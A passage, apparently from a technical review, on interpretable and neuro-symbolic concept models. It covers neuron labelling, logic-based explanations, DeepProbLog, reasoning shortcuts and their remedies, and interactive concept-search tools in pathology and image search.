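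The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) objects that Mu and Andreas did not validate whether such rules reflect the model. Mu and Andreas did provide some evidence by using the formulas to choose words and image patches that changed the networks' answers in predictable ways. This is a better test than measuring overlap, though it covers only selected neurons.

### Labels from a formal reasoner

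*Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) labels neurons by concept induction, in which a program searches for a logical description that separates positive from negative examples. The paper examines a layer of 64 neurons near the output of a network that classifies ten kinds of scene. For each neuron, the positive examples are images that activate it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative examples are images that activate it to at most 20%.

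People had already listed the objects in each image. Dalal and colleagues link these objects to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. The hierarchy allows the program to generalise. If one positive image contains a skyscraper and another a cottage, for instance, it can infer that both contain a building. The program ranks each candidate description $E$ by its coverage:

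$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{\text{positives that satisfy } E \;+\; \text{negatives that do not}}{\text{all examples}}$$

Each resulting label is one class or two joined by AND, such as "mountain AND bushes". Fifty of the 64 neurons responded to at least one image, and all fifty got a label with coverage of at least 0.96.

Dalal and colleagues then searched Google Images for each label and counted it as confirmed if at least 80% of the resulting images activated the neuron. Only 20 labels passed. "Paper towels AND jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the new images activated its neuron. Its coverage was probably high because positive examples are scarce. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, a description that fits no image would have a coverage of 0.99.

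In a further test on images that had been set aside, 19 of the 20 confirmed neurons responded significantly more strongly to their own label than to others. Many still often responded to images with other labels. The neuron labelled "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway, was active for 97.5% of the matching images but also for 85.4% of the rest. Requiring two neurons to be active together reduces such false alarms. One "building" neuron was active for 72% of images found with other labels, but only 43% of those images activated both it and a second "building" neuron. The pair also detected fewer of the building images, 80% compared with 89% for the first neuron alone.

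By the same test, GPT-4 produced confirmed labels for 27 neurons and CLIP-Dissect for eight. Many of GPT-4's labels, such as "kitchen" and "street scene", nearly repeat the names of the network's classes, so they are of little use in explaining how the network recognises those classes. But people found GPT-4's labels easier to understand than those from concept induction. The main advantage of concept induction is that anyone can trace a label back to the annotations and the hierarchy.

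Neither method changes the network, so its accuracy stays the same. Their formulas describe when a neuron is active, but not how the network combines its neurons into an answer.

### Which concepts are enough, and which would change the answer

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) explains a network's prediction by erasing concepts from its activations. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that is enough to preserve the prediction, whichever other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set of concepts whose erasure can change the prediction while all the others are kept. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset would work.

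Suppose a network gives an image 2 points for water, 1 for a mast and 1 for a hull, and classifies it as a ship if the total is at least 3. The image contains all three concepts.

| Concepts kept | Points | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Water, mast, hull | 4 | Ship |
| Water, mast | 3 | Ship |
| Water, hull | 3 | Ship |
| Mast, hull | 2 | Not ship |
| Any one, or none | 2 or less | Not ship |

The abductive explanations are {water, mast} and {water, hull}. The contrastive ones are {water} and {mast, hull}, since erasing either set takes the total below 3. Together they amount to the rule "water AND (mast OR hull)". Every contrastive explanation shares a concept with every abductive one. Otherwise we could erase the contrastive set and leave the abductive set intact, and the answer would have to both change and stay the same. Canizales and colleagues use three search algorithms, one of which uses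 this fact to find each kind of explanation from the other.

Checking every combination of 300 concepts is impossible, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original answer. A single test with all the other concepts erased is then enough to show that a set is sufficient. The assumption can fail. Suppose the image also contains a crane, which subtracts 1 point, so that the full total is 3. Keeping only water and the mast gives 3 points and passes the test, but restoring the crane lowers the total to 2. Canizales and colleagues report evidence that their networks mostly behave as assumed, but the test guarantees sufficiency only when the assumption holds.

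It also depends on erasing a concept without disturbing the others, which some procedures fail to do. They obtain a direction for each concept by feeding captions to CLIP, a vision-language model, and use learned linear maps to convert a network's activations to CLIP's space and back. One of the three erasure procedures they tried often changed the predictions of VGG19, an image classifier, even when it erased nothing, so they didn't use it for that network.

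An image can have hundreds of valid explanations. For cars that one network classified correctly, one combination of methods found an average of 548 abductive explanations per image. Yet in most groups of images, ten or fewer explanations covered every image, and explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than longer ones. Some of the most widely applicable explanations used strange concepts, such as "fairy" and "coal" for satellite images of annual crops. The network may use odd features, or the direction that CLIP associates with "fairy" may capture something else in those images.

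These explanations are still separate from the network and don't affect its accuracy. But they are better evidence of what the network uses than overlap scores are, because they come from changing its activations and recomputing its answer.

### Extracting rules from a network trained on concepts

Rules are easier to extract from a network trained to use few concepts. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of networks that take concept scores as input and give a logical formula for each class.

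Take the species that has either a white breast or black wings, but never both. After training, the method rounds each concept score and each answer to 0 or 1 and lists the results in a truth table. A bird with scores of 0.2 and 0.7 becomes the row (0, 1), and one with 0.6 and 0.3 becomes (1, 0). The network recognises the species in both rows. Each such row becomes a series of concepts joined by AND, and OR joins the rows:

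$$(\text{white breast} \wedge \neg\,\text{black wings}) \;\vee\; (\neg\,\text{white breast} \wedge \text{black wings})$$

Here $\wedge$ means AND, $\vee$ means OR and $\neg$ means NOT.

With 112 bird attributes, every row would contain 112 terms. Ciravegna and colleagues therefore penalise large weights during training and remove connections or concepts that matter little. They can also keep only the most common rows. The drawbacks depend on how they prune. Limiting every neuron to a few inputs gives each one a readable rule, but the network learns poorly. Removing only unimportant input concepts preserves most of the network's ability to learn. Pruning separately for each example leaves the network unchanged, but the resulting rule may not hold for other examples of the class.

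A closely related network makes the concepts compete. For each class, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, add up the absolute weights leaving concept $j$ to get $\gamma_j$ and convert these totals into shares:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\gamma_j/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{\gamma_l/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the concepts with the largest totals dominate the shares. The network scales each concept's score by its share. Training penalises the entropy of the shares, which is lowest when one concept has the entire share. The rule includes only concepts whose share is at least half the largest share.

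| Task | This network | Ordinary network | Decision tree | Rule agrees with this network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival after intensive care | 79.1% | 77.8% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Electoral democracy or not | 94.5% | 94.5% | 85.6% | 90.9% |
| Odd or even digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Bird species | 93.0% | 93.1% | 81.6% | 99.9% |

The bird accuracies are well above those in other studies, so they are useful only for comparison with one another. Limiting the concepts barely reduced accuracy, and the rules were far shorter than those of decision trees. But the rule only summarizes the network, which still calculates its answer without using the rule. For intensive care patients, the rule and the network give different answers about a fifth of the time, and Rudin's objection applies because a doctor who reads the rule can't tell which patients those are.

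Rounding concept scores to 0 or 1 is one possible reason a rule doesn't match the network. Two patients with scores of (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both end up with (0, 1), so if the network treats them differently, no rule over yes-or-no concepts can match it for both.

The rules can also change from one training run to the next. Barbiero and colleagues trained the network on five different portions of the data and measured how consistently the same concepts appeared in the rules. Consistency was 100% for digits, 36% for birds and 29% for intensive care. When several sets of concepts predict the answer about equally well, the set that appears in the rule depends partly on the training examples.

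### Evaluating a rule on uncertain concepts

If a rule is to produce the answer itself, the model has to evaluate it on scores such as 0.9 for "yellow" and 0.2 for "round". Fuzzy logic treats these scores as degrees of truth. NOT turns $x$ into $1 - x$, so "NOT round" is 0.8. Product logic multiplies the parts of an AND, while minimum logic takes the smallest:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72 \qquad\qquad \min(0.9,\, 0.8) = 0.8$$

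The choice between product logic and minimum logic matters more as rules get longer. A rule that requires ten concepts, each with a score of 0.9, scores 0.35 under product logic and 0.9 under minimum logic. Product logic therefore makes long rules hard to satisfy. Minimum logic avoids this, but only the weakest concept affects the result, so training gets a signal from only one concept at a time.

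In the Deep Concept Reasoner, neural networks write the rule and fuzzy logic evaluates it. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, start from concept embeddings, which represent each concept by a vector as well as a truth score. For every class, one small network reads a concept's vector and decides whether the concept should appear as it is or with NOT. The result is called a literal. A second network gives the concept a relevance $r_i$ between 0 and 1. If $\ell_i$ is the truth of the literal, the score for the class under minimum logic is

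$$\hat{y} = \min_i \, \max(1 - r_i,\; \ell_i)$$

For "banana", "soft" is irrelevant ($r_i = 0$), so its term is 1 whatever its truth value and can't lower the minimum. "Yellow" and "NOT round" have a relevance of 1 and contribute 0.9 and 0.8, so the score is 0.8.

Evaluating the rule is the last step of the computation, so the rule always matches the model's answer for that fruit. But the model generates a new rule for every input, and the choice of rule can determine the answer. For the same fruit, "yellow AND NOT round" scores 0.8 and "NOT yellow AND NOT round" scores 0.1. Someone who sees only the chosen rule can't tell why the networks chose it over the other.

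The Deep Concept Reasoner was up to about 25% better than other interpretable models at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The gains were largest on tasks where the concept vectors contain information that the concept scores lack. A fixed rule over the scores couldn't recover that information, so it must enter through the choice of rule.

Barbiero and colleagues describe a whole class by rounding the rules for individual examples and joining them with OR. On artificial tasks and on sums of handwritten digits, the rules they report matched the known ones, and the rounded versions disagreed with the model at most 0.02% of the time. They acknowledge that, in general, the combined rules may not match the model's exact reasoning. The rules can also be long. If all concepts seem equally relevant, the default setting keeps about half of them, which would be 56 of the 112 bird attributes.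 Users can adjust the setting to get shorter rules.

### Logic gates inside a bottleneck

In *LogicCBMs*, Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025) learn formulas that stay the same for every image. They insert a layer of logic gates between a concept bottleneck model's concepts and its answer. Each gate takes two concepts and learns which of the 16 logical functions of two inputs to use. One is XOR ("one or the other, but not both"). Its fuzzy version is $a + b - 2ab$, so scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.74. The final score for a class is a weighted sum of the gates' outputs.

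In this model, adding logic increased accuracy. It reached 81.1% on birds, compared with 75.2% for an ordinary bottleneck in the same tests, and 68.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 55.4%. This may be partly because a weighted sum of concepts can't express XOR. But the baseline may have been weak, since Koh and colleagues' joint bottleneck reached 80.1% on birds without any gates. In another comparison, using true bird concepts, the gates reached 64% and a Logic Explained Network reached 51%, but that network was the variant with few inputs per neuron, which learns worst.

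The gates learned the correct rule in artificial tasks built on XOR. It is harder to say whether they learn meaningful rules from photographs, because random pairs of concepts worked as well as learned pairs. Vemuri and colleagues suggest that with enough gates, some will contain useful pairs and the final layer can select them.

Individual gates are also easy to misread. For the ringed kingfisher, one gate is "spotted wings IMPLIES black upper parts". An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, so this gate is fully on for any bird without spotted wings. A birdwatcher might take it as evidence that the bird has both marks. Each gate combines only two concepts, but the full explanation of a class is a list of weighted gates, which leaves the same question of how the items combine.

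### Reasoning with rules that people supply

When people already know the rules, the model needs to learn only the concepts. DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, combines neural networks with a logic program written by a person. Its standard test uses pictures of two handwritten digits. The program contains the rules of addition, and the training examples are labeled only with the sum, not the individual digits.

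The network produces a probability for each possible digit. To find the probability of an answer $y$, the model adds up the probabilities of all combinations of concept values that lead to it under the rules:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c \,:\, \text{rules give } y} \; \prod_i P(c_i \mid x)$$

Suppose the network assigns the first digit a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 5, and the second a probability of 0.7 of being a 5 and 0.3 of being a 3. Two combinations, 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, give a sum of 8, so the probability of that sum is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, given the pictures, errors about the two digits are independent.

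The same formula explains how the network can learn digits from sums. If the correct sum is 8, adding 0.01 to the probability that the first digit is 3 raises the probability of the right answer by 0.007, while adding 0.01 to the probability that it is 5 raises it by only 0.003. Training therefore favours 3. Over many pairs, the network has to read each picture in a way that fits the sums it appears in.

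For "yellow AND NOT round", this method gives 0.72 if the two concepts are independent, the same as product logic. The methods differ when a concept appears more than once. For example, "yellow" is logically equivalent to "(yellow AND round) OR (yellow AND NOT round)", but fuzzy logic gives the two formulas different values. Product logic evaluates an OR as $x + y - xy$, and minimum logic takes the larger value.

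| Method | "Yellow" | The longer formula |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Product logic | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Minimum logic | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The probabilities are the same because the method considers complete combinations, and no fruit can be both round and not round. Fuzzy logic treats the two halves of the formula as if they were unrelated, but it is faster because it evaluates each part of the formula only once. Two digits have 100 combinations, but ten digits have 10 billion. DeepProbLog reduces the computation by reusing calculations that combinations share, although the computation can still grow exponentially for some rules.

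Barbiero and colleagues report that DeepProbLog got 97.2% of the sums right. Logic Tensor Networks, which evaluates supplied rules with fuzzy logic, reached 98.0%, so the inconsistency in the table did not visibly reduce accuracy on this task. The Deep Concept Reasoner, which also had to learn the rules, reached 97.4%.

If a system read each digit correctly 98.6% of the time, with independent errors, it would get about 97.2% of the sums right, so misread digits are enough to explain DeepProbLog's errors. Unlike the rules of addition, a doctor's rules for diagnosing melanoma have exceptions, and a model that must follow those rules will misdiagnose the exceptions.

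DeepProbLog computes its answer by applying a rule that a person wrote, at whatever length they chose. The answer therefore always follows from the concepts, but this alone doesn't ensure that an image the network labels "3" shows a three.

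## Can the rules be right while the concepts are wrong?

In the driving example from Marconato and colleagues, a car must stop if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. A network detects the two concepts in the image, and a program applies the rule. The training images are labelled only with the correct action, "stop" or "go", because labelling every concept would cost too much. The network can therefore output "red light" whenever there is a pedestrian, or even swap the two concepts, and the program will still choose the correct action.

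Like leakage, a reasoning shortcut of this kind is a failure of grounding, but it can be more complete. A leaky score for "red light" still mostly tracks red lights, whereas after a reasoning shortcut the score may track something else altogether. Passing on each concept only as a yes or no prevents most leakage but doesn't help with reasoning shortcuts.

Nobody knows how common reasoning shortcuts are in real applications, but Marconato and colleagues cite nine papers in which models learned them under ordinary training conditions.

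### Counting the shortcuts

An image can show four combinations of the two concepts. For each one, the network can report anything that leads to the correct action.

| The image shows | Correct action | The network may report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
| A pedestrian only | Stop | A pedestrian, a red light or both |
| A red light only | Stop | A pedestrian, a red light or both |
| Both | Stop | A pedestrian, a red light or both |

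Three of the combinations have three options each, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings from true to reported concepts give perfect answers. One is the intended mapping, and the other 26 are shortcuts.

In general, let $\alpha$ be a mapping that turns each true combination of concepts $c$ into the combination the network reports, and let $\beta$ be the rules, which turn a combination into an answer. A reasoning shortcut is any mapping that the network could learn, other than the intended one, for which $\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta(c)$ for every combination in the training data $D$. The number of shortcuts is

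$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta(c) \text{ for every } c \in D\big] - 1$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of mappings that the network can learn and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the network can learn any mapping and every combination occurs in training, an answer that follows from $M$ combinations contributes a factor of $M^M$ to the sum. In the driving example, that gives $1^1 \times 3^3 = 27$.

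A second task reduces the number of possible mappings. Suppose that in an emergency the car stops only for pedestrians, and that a separate signal tells the program when there is an emergency. "A red light only" now means stop under normal conditions and go in an emergency. No other combination leads to the same two actions, so the network has to report it correctly. "A pedestrian only" and "both" still mean stop in either case, so the network may report each as either "a pedestrian only" or "both". This leaves 2 × 2 = 4 mappings. All four get pedestrians right, and the network can only be wrong about whether there is also a red light when a pedestrian is present.

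Alternatively, we can keep the single task but require each reported concept to depend only on its own true value. The network must report "neither" for an empty road, so each concept must be off whenever its object is absent. When there is a pedestrian but no red light, "red light" is off, so only "pedestrian" can make the car stop. The same argument applies when there is a red light but no pedestrian, so only the intended mapping remains.

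These counts assume that every combination occurs in training, that the model's answers are perfect and that both tasks use the same mapping. If no training image showed a pedestrian and a red light together, the network could output anything for that combination. The number of mappings for the single task would rise from 27 to 36, and in 9 of them the car would drive on when it encountered both.

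The counts are also based on the assumption that the network treats all images with the same true concepts alike. A real network might label half the pedestrians as red lights, or give each concept a probability of 50%. For models that use probabilities, such as DeepProbLog, Marconato and colleagues report that such mixtures can occur only if at least one of the counted shortcuts exists. Models that use fuzzy logic don't always have this guarantee. The count also doesn't give the chance of learning a shortcut, because training may make some mappings more likely than others.

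### Four causes

Each part of the formula corresponds to a cause of shortcuts, and the first cause is the rules. If the rule computed $2c_1 + c_2$ from two yes-or-no concepts, each combination of concepts would give a different answer, so there would be no shortcuts. The rule "pedestrian or red light" allows shortcuts because three combinations give the same answer.

The second cause is the training data. Suppose a model learns digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and reads each digit separately with the same network. It can read the 4 and the 5 as any of ten pairs that add up to 9, and the 3 and the 2 as any of six pairs that add up to 5, so 60 mappings fit. In one of them, it reads the 4 as a 3 and the 5 as a 6. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut. With 5 + 5 = 10, the 5 can only be read correctly, and therefore so can the 4. With 5 + 3 = 8,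 the same is true of the 3 and then the 2.

The third cause is the training objective, which usually rewards only correct answers. Researchers can add a penalty that applies when a second network fails to reconstruct the image from the reported concepts. A network that labels both 2 and 4 as "3" would then incur this penalty, because the second network can't reconstruct two different digits from the same label.

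The last cause is the family of functions that the network can learn. DeepProbLog's standard test, adding two handwritten digits, has no shortcuts if all 100 pairs of digits occur in training, because the same network classifies each image separately. If one network processed both images together and could output any pair with the right sum, about $5 \times 10^{78}$ mappings would fit the training data.

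Rules of the form "if A, then B" can also fail in a simpler way, because they are true whenever A is false. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) describe a digit classifier that gets no labelled sixes and instead gets the rule "if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6". The network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9, and it may never learn what a 6 looks like. Their remedy ties each of the network's outputs to one specific logical statement, so that a broken rule leads to a correction of the output responsible.

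### When the model learns the rules too

So far, a person has supplied the correct rules. But a concept bottleneck model learns its final step from data, and many neuro-symbolic models also learn their rules. Without concept labels, such a model can get both the concepts and the rule wrong in ways that cancel out. In the driving example, "pedestrian" could be on only when there are no pedestrians on the road, and the rule could use it as if it meant "no pedestrians". If the model can learn any yes-or-no rule over the two concepts, 216 combinations of a mapping and a rule fit the data, compared with 27 mappings when the rule is fixed. Some of these combinations are harmless, because renaming the concepts would give the intended model.

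Concept labels remove many of these shortcuts, but Marconato and colleagues note that accurate concepts don't guarantee the right rule. If no training image shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the rule "stop for one or the other, but not both" fits the training data as well as the correct rule. A model that learned it would drive on when both appeared together, even though it recognised them.

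### Why test accuracy doesn't reveal a shortcut

Researchers usually test a model on images from the same source as the training images. A shortcut gives the right answer for every combination in those images, so the model passes, and it would also pass a larger test of the same kind. Comparing the reported concepts with true labels would expose many shortcuts, but these models are attractive because they don't need concept labels.

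When there are no concept labels, researchers can train several networks and compare the concepts they predict. If the networks are equally accurate on the task but predict a concept differently, the task has shortcuts. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has none, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

The error matters when the rules change. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency, and the network labels pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive on when there are people in the road, even though the rule is correct and the program applies it correctly. New data can also cause failures, for example when a pedestrian and a red light appear together and the training data never included that combination.

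Explanations and safety checks can fail even when the answers are right. The car may stop for a pedestrian but report a red light as the reason. An engineer might prove formally that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" concept is on. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't cover pedestrians for whom the concept stays off.

Marconato and colleagues don't conclude that models with shortcuts are useless. Shortcuts do no harm if someone needs only accurate answers that obey the rules on familiar data. They cause harm when someone interprets the concepts or uses them for another purpose, which is often the reason for having them.

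### How hard it is to rule shortcuts out

Checking a task for shortcuts before training anything would be safest, but trying every possible mapping soon becomes impossible. With $k$ yes-or-no concepts there are $2^k$ combinations and $(2^k)^{2^k}$ possible mappings, which is 256 for two concepts, about 17 million for three and about $2 \times 10^{19}$ for four.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, studied tasks with as many network outputs as concept names, where the rules limit which name can belong to which output. They showed that deciding whether such a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. One alternative assignment of names is enough to prove that a shortcut exists, and it can be checked quickly, but there is no known short proof of absence that works for every task. If an algorithm could decide this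 in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grew only as a power of the task's size, then every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, could also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Finding the smallest set of labels that removes them all is also hard in general.

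Takemura and colleagues prove that a task has a shortcut if two of its concepts can trade places without breaking the rules, as pedestrians and red lights can. They also show that a task can have shortcuts even when no two concepts can be swapped. Their counterexample has three outputs, each of which must be one more than the previous output, with 0 following 2. The assignments (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit, although swapping any two values breaks a rule.

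These results describe the worst case, and particular tasks can be easy. Takemura and colleagues wrote a search program and ran it on eight tasks from rsbench, Bortolotti and colleagues' 2024 benchmark collection for studying reasoning shortcuts. The search stopped after 10,000 assignments and took about half a second or less per task. For the driving and visual logic tasks, they used only a few of the rules' consequences, so the full training data might allow fewer shortcuts than the search found.

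One of the tasks, MNIST-Half, is small enough to solve by hand. The digits run from 0 to 4, and training includes only the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix 0 and 1. The others allow three readings of the digits 2, 3 and 4:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| First shortcut | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Second shortcut | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Both shortcuts give two different digits the same value. The first maps both 2 and 4 to "3", and the second maps both 1 and 3 to "1". Requiring a different value for every digit removes both shortcuts. In MNIST-EvenOdd, which uses all ten digits but only sums of two even or two odd digits, the same requirement reduces the number of shortcuts from 35 to 1. In BDD-OIA, a driving task with real dashcam images and 21 concepts, the search for shortcuts reached its limit of 10,000 with or without the requirement.

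Takemura and colleagues also removed shortcuts by fixing the correct name of one output at a time. The four digit tasks needed only one or two fixes, but BDD-OIA needed 21, one for every concept, so the rules did not reduce the number of labels needed in that version of the task. Takemura and colleagues report that the procedure failed on a second driving task with 21 outputs, which is puzzling because fixing all 21 leaves only one possible assignment of names.

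### What the remedies cost

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. They can be expensive, and in the worst case someone has to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. A vision-language model can supply labels cheaply, but with errors. In Marconato and colleagues' overview, concept labels prevented shortcuts on arithmetic and visual logic tasks but not on BDD-OIA. Of the ten remedies in the overview, researchers had tried four on BDD-OIA, and none had worked.

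Training on several tasks at once requires answers for the additional tasks instead of concept labels, and the choice of tasks matters. The following numbers are for the two examples, one with the digits 4 and 5 and the other with 3 and 2, when the same network reads each digit separately.

| Answers in the training data | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| The sum | 60 |
| The sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
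| The sum and the product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

Four mappings fit both the sum and the product, although Marconato and colleagues write that only the intended one does. Swapping 4 with 5 changes neither answer, and neither does swapping 3 with 2. The comparison removes the three unintended mappings because it depends on the order of the digits.

Reconstruction needs no labels. It can exclude shortcuts that merge different concepts, like the two in MNIST-Half, but not shortcuts that only swap them. It also works poorly when the concepts describe only a small part of a complicated image. The second network would need far more information than "pedestrian" and "red light" to redraw a street.

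Separate concept extractors, which process each object on its own, take little extra work when the input already comes in parts, such as two images of digits. For a dashcam image, someone has to mark the objects or rely on an object detector, which makes mistakes. Processing objects separately also doesn't always prevent the network from learning the wrong concepts. For example, if the images show only zeros and ones, and the task is to say whether two digits differ, a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 always gives the right answer.

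Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use prototypes to make a few labels go further. Their network turns an image into a point $z$, and the prototype $p_c$ of each concept is the average position of its labelled examples. The probability of a concept depends on how close the image is to each prototype:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\|z - p_c\|^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\|z - p_{c'}\|^2}}$$

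If an image's squared distance is 1 from the prototype for "4" and 3 from the prototype for "9", and the other prototypes are far away, the probability of "4" is about 0.88. When an unlabelled image leads to a wrong answer, training moves the point that represents it by an amount that depends on the error and on how close the point is to each prototype, whereas in an ordinary network the correction depends on the error alone. To learn a shortcut, the prototype network would have to place most fours near the labelled example of some other digit.

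With one labelled image per concept, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for concepts from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes. Part of the gain came from the labels. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia first trained an ordinary DeepProbLog network on the same labelled images and altered copies of them, it reached 55% on MNIST-EvenOdd and 91% on Kand-Logic, so prototypes added much more on the first task than on the second.

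They also compared prototypes with other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. Besides DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, they tested a network trained with semantic loss, which penalizes concepts and answers that break the rules. The entropy remedy rewards a network for using all the concepts about equally often. The table gives the F1 score for concepts.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
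|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Reconstruction | 7% | 1% | 5% |
| Entropy | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| All three | 98% | 35% | 95% |
| Prototypes, one label per digit | 96% | 98% | 95% |

Networks trained with the reconstruction penalty used only about three of the ten digits, even though the penalty should discourage merging digits. Ruling out a shortcut in theory doesn't guarantee that training will find the better solution. The comparison with ordinary labels gives prototypes a slight advantage, because they included an example of every digit, while the labels gave many examples of only two. Coverage clearly matters, because leaving just one Kand-Logic concept without an example lowered DeepProbLog's score with prototypes from 94% to 65%.

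The result on real driving images was much weaker. With 126 labelled images from BDD-OIA, prototypes raised the F1 score from 8% to 16%, and both scores varied by about 15 percentage points between runs. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's theory assumes that images of the same concept form a separate cluster. This assumption is plausible for handwritten digits but much less so for pedestrians in a crowded street.

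### Marking the doubtful concepts

If some shortcuts remain, a model can at least assign low confidence to the affected concepts. Ordinary neuro-symbolic models, however, tend to be very confident even about concepts with the wrong meaning.

In 2024, several of the same researchers introduced bears, a method that trains a group of networks to answer correctly while predicting different concepts. One network might label every pedestrian as a red light, and another might do the reverse. Averaging their predictions gives both concepts a probability near 50%, while "green light", on which the networks agree, keeps a high probability. According to Marconato and colleagues, five to ten networks are enough.

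A single network usually can't represent this uncertainty, because most neuro-symbolic models treat the concepts in an image as independent. Suppose the task is to decide whether two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, differ. For an image of 1 and 0, the readings (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the right answer, so each should have a probability of 0.5. But if the model gives each digit an independent 0.5 probability of being a 1, it also assigns 0.25 each to (1, 1) and (0, 0). It then assigns "different" a probability of only 0.5, although the answer is certain under either correct reading. Averaging two networks that are each confident in a different one of these readings avoids the problem, because the average gives almost no probability to (1, 1) or (0, 0).

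NeSyDM (2026) needs only one network, which fills in the concepts in several steps so that later concepts can depend on earlier ones. Marconato and colleagues report that it matches or beats the bears method at giving realistic confidence levels and at recognising concepts in unfamiliar data.

Both methods show where a person's effort would help most, but neither corrects the concepts. Asking people to label the lowest-confidence concepts removed shortcuts with fewer labels than using an ordinary model's confidence to choose what to label.

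## What can people learn from interactive concept tools?

Interactive tools let users choose which concepts to examine. A user can define a concept, search the network for it, or change it and watch the output. When people label a model's least certain concepts, by contrast, the labelling method determines what they look at. Some interactive tools change how a model processes every input, whereas the sliders in Furby and colleagues' studies changed one answer at a time. Most of these tools respond quickly because their developers have already run the network on a large collection of inputs and stored the results.

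### Defining a concept with examples

A pathologist who is unsure how to grade a prostate biopsy may look for similar tissue from past patients with known diagnoses. An image search can find tissue that looks similar overall, but the grade may depend on one feature, such as whether the glands have fused. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) built SMILY, a search tool that lets pathologists specify which feature matters.

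A neural network first turns every stored image into a list of 128 numbers. Two pathologists also marked which of 100 images showed each medical concept, and the researchers fitted a concept activation vector (CAV) to each concept. About 20 labelled images gave nearly the same direction as the full set. On screen, the pathologist sees the patient's image, about 15 similar images and a slider for each concept. If $q$ is the list for the patient's image and $v_c$ is the CAV, moving the slider by $t$ changes the search to

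$$q' = q + t\,v_c$$

and the tool shows the images closest to $q'$. The pathologist can also crop the image, or pick good results and search for images close to their average.

Early users found that one concept was ambiguous. When they turned "fused glands" down, they expected to see separate glands, but sometimes the images contained no glands. Cai and colleagues then switched to relative CAVs, which compare a concept with its opposite.

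Pathologists rated a concept's presence in the results at 5.4 out of 7 when a slider was used and 2.6 when it wasn't, without knowing which results came from the slider. Another pathologist, who saw only the images, correctly guessed most of the concepts. For fused glands, this pathologist also named three other concepts, two of which are biologically correlated with fusion.

Twelve pathologists then used SMILY for three difficult prostate images and a conventional search for three others. They rated the information they found with SMILY as more useful (4.7 versus 3.7 out of 7) and trusted the system more, rating it as more capable (6.0 versus 4.7). Their diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the two tools (p = 0.55), though the study was too small to detect a subtle difference.

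Google's Mood Board Search uses the same technique for ideas such as "peaceful". Kim and Lentz (2022) explain in *Enabling Creative Expression with Concept Activation Vectors* that the user uploads images that convey the idea, and can give some of them more weight or add images of the opposite. The tool fits a CAV and finds the closest matches in a collection. It divides each stored image in 15 ways, so it can also show which part matches best. In *Mood Board Search* (2022), Google Research and Nord Projects invite users to check how well the results express their concept.

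Kim and Lentz report artists' impressions rather than results from a controlled test. The artists often found it inspiring when the model's representation of a concept differed from their own, but the same mismatch could be misleading in a pathology lab.

### Browsing what a network has learned

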